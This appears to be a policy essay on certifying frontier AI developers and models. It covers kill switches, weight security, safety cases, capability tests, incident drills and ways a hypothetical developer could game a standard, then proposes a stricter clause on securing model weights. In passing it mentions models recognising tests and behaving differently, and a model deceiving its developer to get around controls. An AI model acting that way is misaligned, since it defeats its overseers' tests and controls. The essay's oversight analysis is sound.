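The ability to shut a model down is also an unusual requirement. It was in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed and in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it again. Their AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).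 More laws should probably include this, because an order to halt a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. An assessor can check it easily by asking the developer to shut down a running model and timing how long it takes. However, a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

### What an assessor could ask for

A certificate for developers could cover security, risk assessment, capability tests, incident handling, internal governance and staff protection. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

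To test security, an assessor could ask for a list of everyone who can read the model's weights, the logs of who did so, and the results of hired experts' attempts to steal the weights. This makes it fairly easy to check protection against ordinary thieves, but protection against a foreign intelligence service is much harder to check, because a better team with a year might succeed where the hired team failed in four weeks. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest having national security experts help write the requirements, since many companies lack their experience with attacks by governments.

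For risk assessment, the developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough. The assessor can check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the developer wrote the assessment before deciding to launch, and whether there are gaps. For example, the July text of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and storing a model, so a safety case that considered only customers would be incomplete.

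A comparison is easier to test than a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, which nobody can verify. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case to decide whether it adds a "minimal" or a "substantial" risk. An assessor could, for instance, give the same difficult task to a group with the model and a group with only a search engine.

For capability tests, the assessor needs the full logs, the exact model version, the number of attempts and a list of the tools the model could use. The assessor should also be free to repeat the tests. Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to check, because a model either gets into the simulated network or doesn't. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is harder to do safely, and there is no settled way to test whether a model would work against its developer.

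Even a test run in good faith can underestimate a model. Eliciting a model's full ability takes skill with prompts, tools and extra training, and the best method varies from model to model. Schuett and colleagues therefore think that a developer's own staff are best placed to do this work. An outside assessor would need their help, or enough access and time to learn what they know.

To test incident handling, the assessor could read the developer's incident log and then run a drill. A test agent might try to contact a forbidden server, and the assessor would measure how long the developer took to notice. The drill shows how well the monitoring works, but the assessor can't confirm that the log is complete, because incidents that nobody noticed wouldn't be in it.

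The definition of an incident matters too. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that under the federal draft of June 2026, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. The draft would therefore cover near misses that the state laws leave out, but it omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include. A certificate could cover both near misses and this kind of deception.

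Internal governance is harder to check in practice than on paper. A company can produce a chart showing that the head of safety can stop a launch, even if nobody has ever dared to use that power. An assessor would learn more from the last three decisions in which safety staff objected, including the minutes and what happened next. If the company can't find three, its safety staff may agree with everything, or it may not be recording their objections. The assessor should also ask whether anyone's bonus depends on launching on time.

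To check how well staff are protected, the assessor can read employment contracts and test the anonymous reporting channel. Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Confidential interviews help, as long as the assessor rather than the company chooses whom to interview. An anonymous survey would be cheap, and Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who acted for the FAA shows that such a survey can reveal pressure on staff before an accident.

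Most of this evidence is confidential. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. Printing the level on a certificate would help customers, who might otherwise mistake a six-week review for continuous checking.

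### Certifying the organization and certifying the model

A capability test measures one version of one model. Evidence about security, governance, staff protection and incident handling is mostly about the company. A risk assessment can cover either the model or the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, and not just a single system.

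The two kinds of certificate should last for different periods. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could have its organization assessed once a year. A certificate for its model, Kestrel, should expire whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change substantially. Smaller updates should require a quick repeat of the main tests.

Neither certificate can replace the other. Boeing was a very experienced manufacturer, but the 737 MAX was unsafe when the FAA approved it. Even if Kestrel passed every capability test, a thief could copy its weights the following week and remove its safeguards. A license to begin training has to rely on the organization's certificate, since there is no model yet, but a license to release a model should require both.

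### How to bend a standard without breaking it

Kestrel broke into a simulated company network. Suppose Larkfield wants a certificate for Kestrel without fixing this problem. Larkfield could get one legally in several ways.

Larkfield could take advantage of vague wording, for example by deciding that a multiple-choice quiz about computer security meets a requirement for "appropriate" hacking tests. The companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set risk thresholds accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", as Raman and colleagues note. A threshold such as "significantly helps attackers" doesn't meet that condition until somebody defines "significantly".

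If Larkfield can choose its own tests, it could drop the simulated network and accurately report that Kestrel fails three older tests.

Weak testing effort is harder to spot. Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 3 in 10 on the AI Security Institute's easier network. At that rate, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have a 70 percent chance of seeing the model fail. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 3 percent. Larkfield could also weaken the test by taking away Kestrel's tools or stopping each attempt after ten minutes. A report of "no successful attacks" means little unless it states how many attempts the tester allowed, how long each could run, and which tools the model had.

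When Larkfield knows the questions in advance, it can train Kestrel to refuse those particular requests, while anyone who words them differently can still use the ability. The result is also less reliable if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if the developer is honest.

Larkfield could also change its framework late. Suppose it promised in January to add safeguards to any model that "breaks into" the network. After Kestrel does so in June, Larkfield changes the words to "reliably breaks into" and launches Kestrel without the safeguards. Even under California's 30-day publication rule, customers could have been using Kestrel for a month before the change became public.

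Better drafting of the standard would fix only the vague wording. The other methods would still work under a clearly worded standard if the developer controlled the tests, knew the questions or could amend the document.

### Principles or detailed rules

A principle sets a goal and leaves the method to the company, much like telling motorists to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule requires or forbids something specific, like a speed limit of 70 miles an hour.

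Schuett and colleagues compare rules and principles for regulating frontier AI. Rules are cheaper to enforce, and companies know in advance what they may do. But rules go out of date, and companies can follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it installed software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions only during official tests. Principles last longer and encourage companies to find better methods, but they are harder to enforce, and officials may apply them arbitrarily.

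Lawmakers don't have to choose one approach for everything. Schuett and colleagues went through nine safety practices and judged separately how specific each requirement should be. Some of their answers, from 2024, were:

| How specific for now | Practices | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly specific | Reporting information about models; receiving reports of ordinary software flaws | Good examples already exist |
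| In between | Securing model weights | Experts can write guidelines, but the right controls depend on each company's systems |
| General | Safety frameworks; capability tests; preventing misuse; checking training data | Methods are still changing, and few best practices exist |

One proposal is to start mostly with principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, while regulators supervise companies closely and quickly build expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The requirements would become more specific as best practices emerged.

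Regulation of nuclear power in the United States moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, which became burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the regulator relied more on principles. Schuett and colleagues point out an important difference from AI, where companies know more than regulators do, whereas the first nuclear regulators knew more than industry because the US military had developed the technology.

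Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, and they accept that different assumptions could favor more rules. The most doubtful is that regulators can judge a company's practices well even if they can't yet write good rules. Assessing a safety case is usually easier than inventing the methods behind it. But an agency as small as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, will struggle to reject a company's claim that its model is "safe and secure".

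They also assume that developers' commercial interests conflict with the public interest, and admit that this could support an argument for either principles or rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle in its own favor or look for gaps in a rule.

This advice suits a regulator that supervises companies and asks for improvements. A regulator that issues licenses also has to refuse some applications, and in the United States it may have to defend a refusal in court, so it needs at least a few specific requirements that a developer can clearly fail. Principles can cover dangers the rules didn't anticipate, although a refusal based only on a principle would be easier to challenge.

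Some tests have also improved since 2024. A rule about hacking could now require a set number of attempts on a difficult simulated network and state which result blocks release, but an equally specific rule about deception would be premature.

### Six protections and their costs

If government wrote the standards, Larkfield could not amend a requirement after a bad result. ARI's September letter to Senate leaders called this the minimum for any federal law. Officials can write vague or outdated standards too, so it matters who advises them and how quickly they can correct mistakes.

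Secret test questions make it harder to train a model to pass, but every use risks exposing them to the developer. ARI also asked for "transparent" evaluations, which seems to conflict with secret tests. The regulator could publish the subjects, method and pass mark while keeping the current questions secret. It could also release retired questions, except those that would help someone build a weapon.

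Having the regulator choose the assessor is probably the best protection against weak testing, provided the assessor is competent.

Published reasons let outsiders see whether the regulator treats developers alike. They matter most for approvals, because without them nobody outside would know enough to object. A developer that is refused a certificate will usually complain, but one that receives a certificate it doesn't deserve has no reason to.

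Scheduled revision keeps a standard up to date and makes it less risky to start with an imperfect one. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. But yearly reviews give companies a regular chance to lobby for weaker requirements, so the regulator should publish what they asked for. The regulator will also need a way to make urgent changes between reviews.

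If officials can suspend a certificate, a developer has a reason to keep meeting the standard after it is certified. Officials may hesitate to act if their only option is to close the whole company. They are more likely to act if they can stop the developer from training its next model while customers continue to use the current one.

Each protection has costs:

| Protection | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy |
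|---|---|---|---|
| Standards written by government | Slow to write and amend | Officials who understand frontier models | Little, unless it relies on classified knowledge |
| Undisclosed tests | New questions needed regularly | Skilled test writers outside the companies | High, since few people can see or criticize the questions |
| Assessors the firm doesn't choose | Each assessor needs time to learn the developer's systems | A pool of qualified assessors | More outsiders see company secrets |
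| Published reasons | Time to write and redact each decision | Staff who can explain technical judgments | Careless publication could help attackers or competitors |
| Scheduled revision | Developers have to adapt to changes | Permanent research staff | Little |
| Power to suspend | Quick to use, but appeals may take months | Officials who can tell a serious breach from a minor one | Some evidence may have to stay secret |

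The shortage of expertise is probably the most serious problem, because five of the protections do little if the people running the tests don't know how. The sixth, assigning assessors, depends on finding qualified ones.

Companies are likely to object most to sharing secrets. The federal draft of June 2026 included audits by organizations that CAISI would license. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one criticism of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Adopting all six protections at once would also be politically difficult. CSIS observes that the heaviest approaches to regulating frontier AI have failed in the states, while more moderate ones have become law.

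### Rewriting a vague clause

A certificate might require a developer to "take reasonable steps to secure model weights". Larkfield lets 400 employees read Kestrel's weights and says this is reasonable because its competitors do the same. An assessor might think 400 is far too many but would have trouble failing the company, because the requirement contains no number or test.

A version that a developer could fail might read:

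1. The developer must keep a list of every copy of the weights and every person and program able to read them. The list must be correct on any day the assessor inspects it.
2. No more than 30 people may be able to read the weights. Nobody may copy them to another system without a second person's approval.
3. The developer must limit the flow of data out of the servers that hold the weights, so that copying a full set would take at least 30 days.
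4. The developer must log every access to the weights for two years. Nobody who can read the weights may be able to alter the log.
5. Twice a year, without warning, a team chosen by the regulator will get an ordinary employee's access and 20 working days to steal a small decoy file stored with the weights. The developer fails if the team gets the file out, or if the developer takes more than 48 hours to detect that someone has opened it.
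6. The developer must also fix any other serious weakness it knows about, even if it meets every requirement in this clause.
7. A developer that fails may not start training another covered model until it passes a new assessment. If it hasn't fixed the fault within 30 days, the regulator may suspend its license.

The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need security experts to set the actual ones. Schuett and colleagues point out that the right controls vary between companies, which is a reason to specify results where possible and let developers choose the software and equipment.

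Larkfield would fail immediately, because 400 is over the limit of 30. If it cut the number to 25, the assessor might still find three forgotten copies on a research server and fail it for an incorrect list. The assessor could reach both findings without judging what is reasonable.

If Kestrel's weights take up 2 terabytes, the data limit would let the servers send out only about 770 kilobytes a second, roughly enough to stream one high-definition video. The regulator would have to decide how to count Kestrel's answers to customers, which also leave those servers and could hide stolen data.

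The clause includes all six protections if the government writes it, reviews the numbers every year and publishes the reasons for each result. The team keeps its methods secret beforehand. The sixth protection keeps a general principle alongside the rules, so that Larkfield can't ignore an obvious hole just because no rule covers it.

The security would slow Larkfield's work somewhat, since researchers who used to open the weights directly would need to go through a colleague or a restricted tool. The regulator would have to compete with developers for people skilled enough to attack a frontier developer. These testers would learn how to steal the weights, so they would need vetting, and the regulator should not publish the details of a weakness until Larkfield has fixed it.
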